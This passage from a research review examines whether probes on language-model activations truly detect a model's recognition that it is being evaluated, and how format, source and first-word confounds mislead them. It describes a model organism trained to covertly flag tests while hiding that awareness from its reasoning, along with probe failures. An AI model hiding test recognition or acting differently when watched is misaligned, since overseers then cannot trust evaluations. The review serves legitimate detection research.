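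These findings don't refute those of Nguyen and colleagues, who used a larger model, different test prompts and a probe trained on yes-or-no questions. They kept the question's format fixed in their training pairs, whereas Devbunova's standard probe could learn format as easily as context. Running their probe on the four groups would show whether it responds to format too. Until then, the baselines for length and special characters are little evidence that it doesn't, because a probe can pass checks on two nuisance variables and still respond to a third.

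### Four groups from different datasets

Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying context is less secure, because context still matches the source of the prompts. Both groups of requests come from ShareGPT, while the tests come from three benchmarks and MuTual. A probe could separate MuTual from ShareGPT by subject matter, and real benchmark questions from DeepSeek's imitations by wording, without representing the idea of a test. This explanation is plausible because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's vectors.

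The casual tests make it even more plausible. Each is only the first line of a dialogue, without the question that made the dialogue a test item, and Devbunova describes it as an approximation. A model has little reason to recognise such a line as part of a test. The standard probe's 0% may therefore be a reasonable result, and the second probe's 100% may mean it learned to recognise MuTual.

The comparison was also uneven because the standard probe had not been trained on casual tests or benchmark-style requests, while the second probe had been trained on other examples from all four groups. A fairer test would use new sources for every group. Devbunova did try both probes on 920 test prompts from two new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes classified every prompt as deployment. A general detector of evaluation context should have classified at least some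 of them as evaluation, although the prompts closely resemble harmful requests that a real user might make.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four groups but asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The best result in 32 runs was an AUC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, but had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. The second probe's near-perfect separation therefore reflects something the model either doesn't recognise as a sign of testing or doesn't report.

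In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of others. The AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even when rewriting reduced one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the models internally represent the difference between evaluation and deployment in a way that doesn't depend on format. The result shows that the probe's signal survives changes in wording, but a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves its topic, so a probe that follows topic would also do well on this test.

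They also examined SAE features in a small Gemma model. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, and most of the features that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts seemed to represent formatting. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that searching for an "evaluation" feature by comparing average activations would probably turn up a formatting feature.

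### Contrasting prompt pairs

Researchers can also build a direction from pairs of prompts that state the context outright. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs from earlier work. One prompt in a pair might say that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the direction separated test prompts from user requests with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

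The two prompts in that example have almost the same format, so format should have little influence on the direction, but it can still affect the evaluation. The test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and the user requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. These datasets differ in many ways, and the direction may respond to some of those differences. In one model, the AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later ones. This might suggest a surface cue, although averaging over all the tokens also separated the prompts in that model's middle layers. A control with random directions is evidence that the separation isn't a general property of the activations, but it can't show which difference between the datasets the direction responds to.

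Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe's scores predicted when a model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than the highest for random directions. The models rarely mentioned being tested, which limits this check. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made such statements more common, so the direction has some connection with the idea of a test, but this doesn't show that it detects tests in ordinary prompts.

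### A separate label for each prompt

All these studies label prompts by their source or wording, which may not match how the model classifies them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get a more direct label in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether probes built on the original model could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared.

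None of the ten probes did so reliably. The table gives the AUC just before the model began reasoning, for the best probe overall and for a prompt-pair probe from the same earlier work that Heidari and colleagues drew on.

| Prompts | Best probe | Prompt-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
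| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The prompt-pair probe had an AUC of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but a nuisance-only baseline did better. Every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. This doesn't prove that the probe used the first word, but the high score is no evidence that it detected anything more. On the other three sets, the probe was near or below chance. On BIG-Bench Hard, its AUC fell to 0.427 when the researchers took the activations from the start of the reasoning instead.

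Nobody would include the prompt's first word in a general list of nuisance variables, but a classifier trained on the words of the prompt would have found it. Such a classifier is a stricter baseline than length or punctuation because it can combine many cues.

### When the model itself relies on format

A model may also recognise a test by its format, in which case format isn't simply a nuisance variable. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but on only 5% of HarmBench prompts. They attribute the high rates on benchmarks like MMLU to structured answer formats, which the original model also often mentioned as evidence of a test.

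Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons, compared with about 60% in models near 12 billion. They acknowledge that stated reasons may not match how a model reached its answer, but their results agree with those for MMLU.

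Holding format constant can therefore remove part of what a researcher wants to measure, as controlling for length did with human preferences. However, a probe that tracks format should still give different results from one that tracks recognition of an evaluation when the model has other information about its situation. When a system message told the model that it was not being evaluated, the sign appeared on only 0.1% of MMLU questions. The model's apparent judgement changed although the questions and their format stayed the same.

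A researcher can control for question format by giving the model the same questions with system messages that either do or do not indicate a test, then checking whether the probe's score changes. A probe that follows only the format of the question should give similar scores in both conditions. The messages need several wordings, including some that describe a test without using words such as "evaluation", because otherwise a probe could pass by detecting those words.
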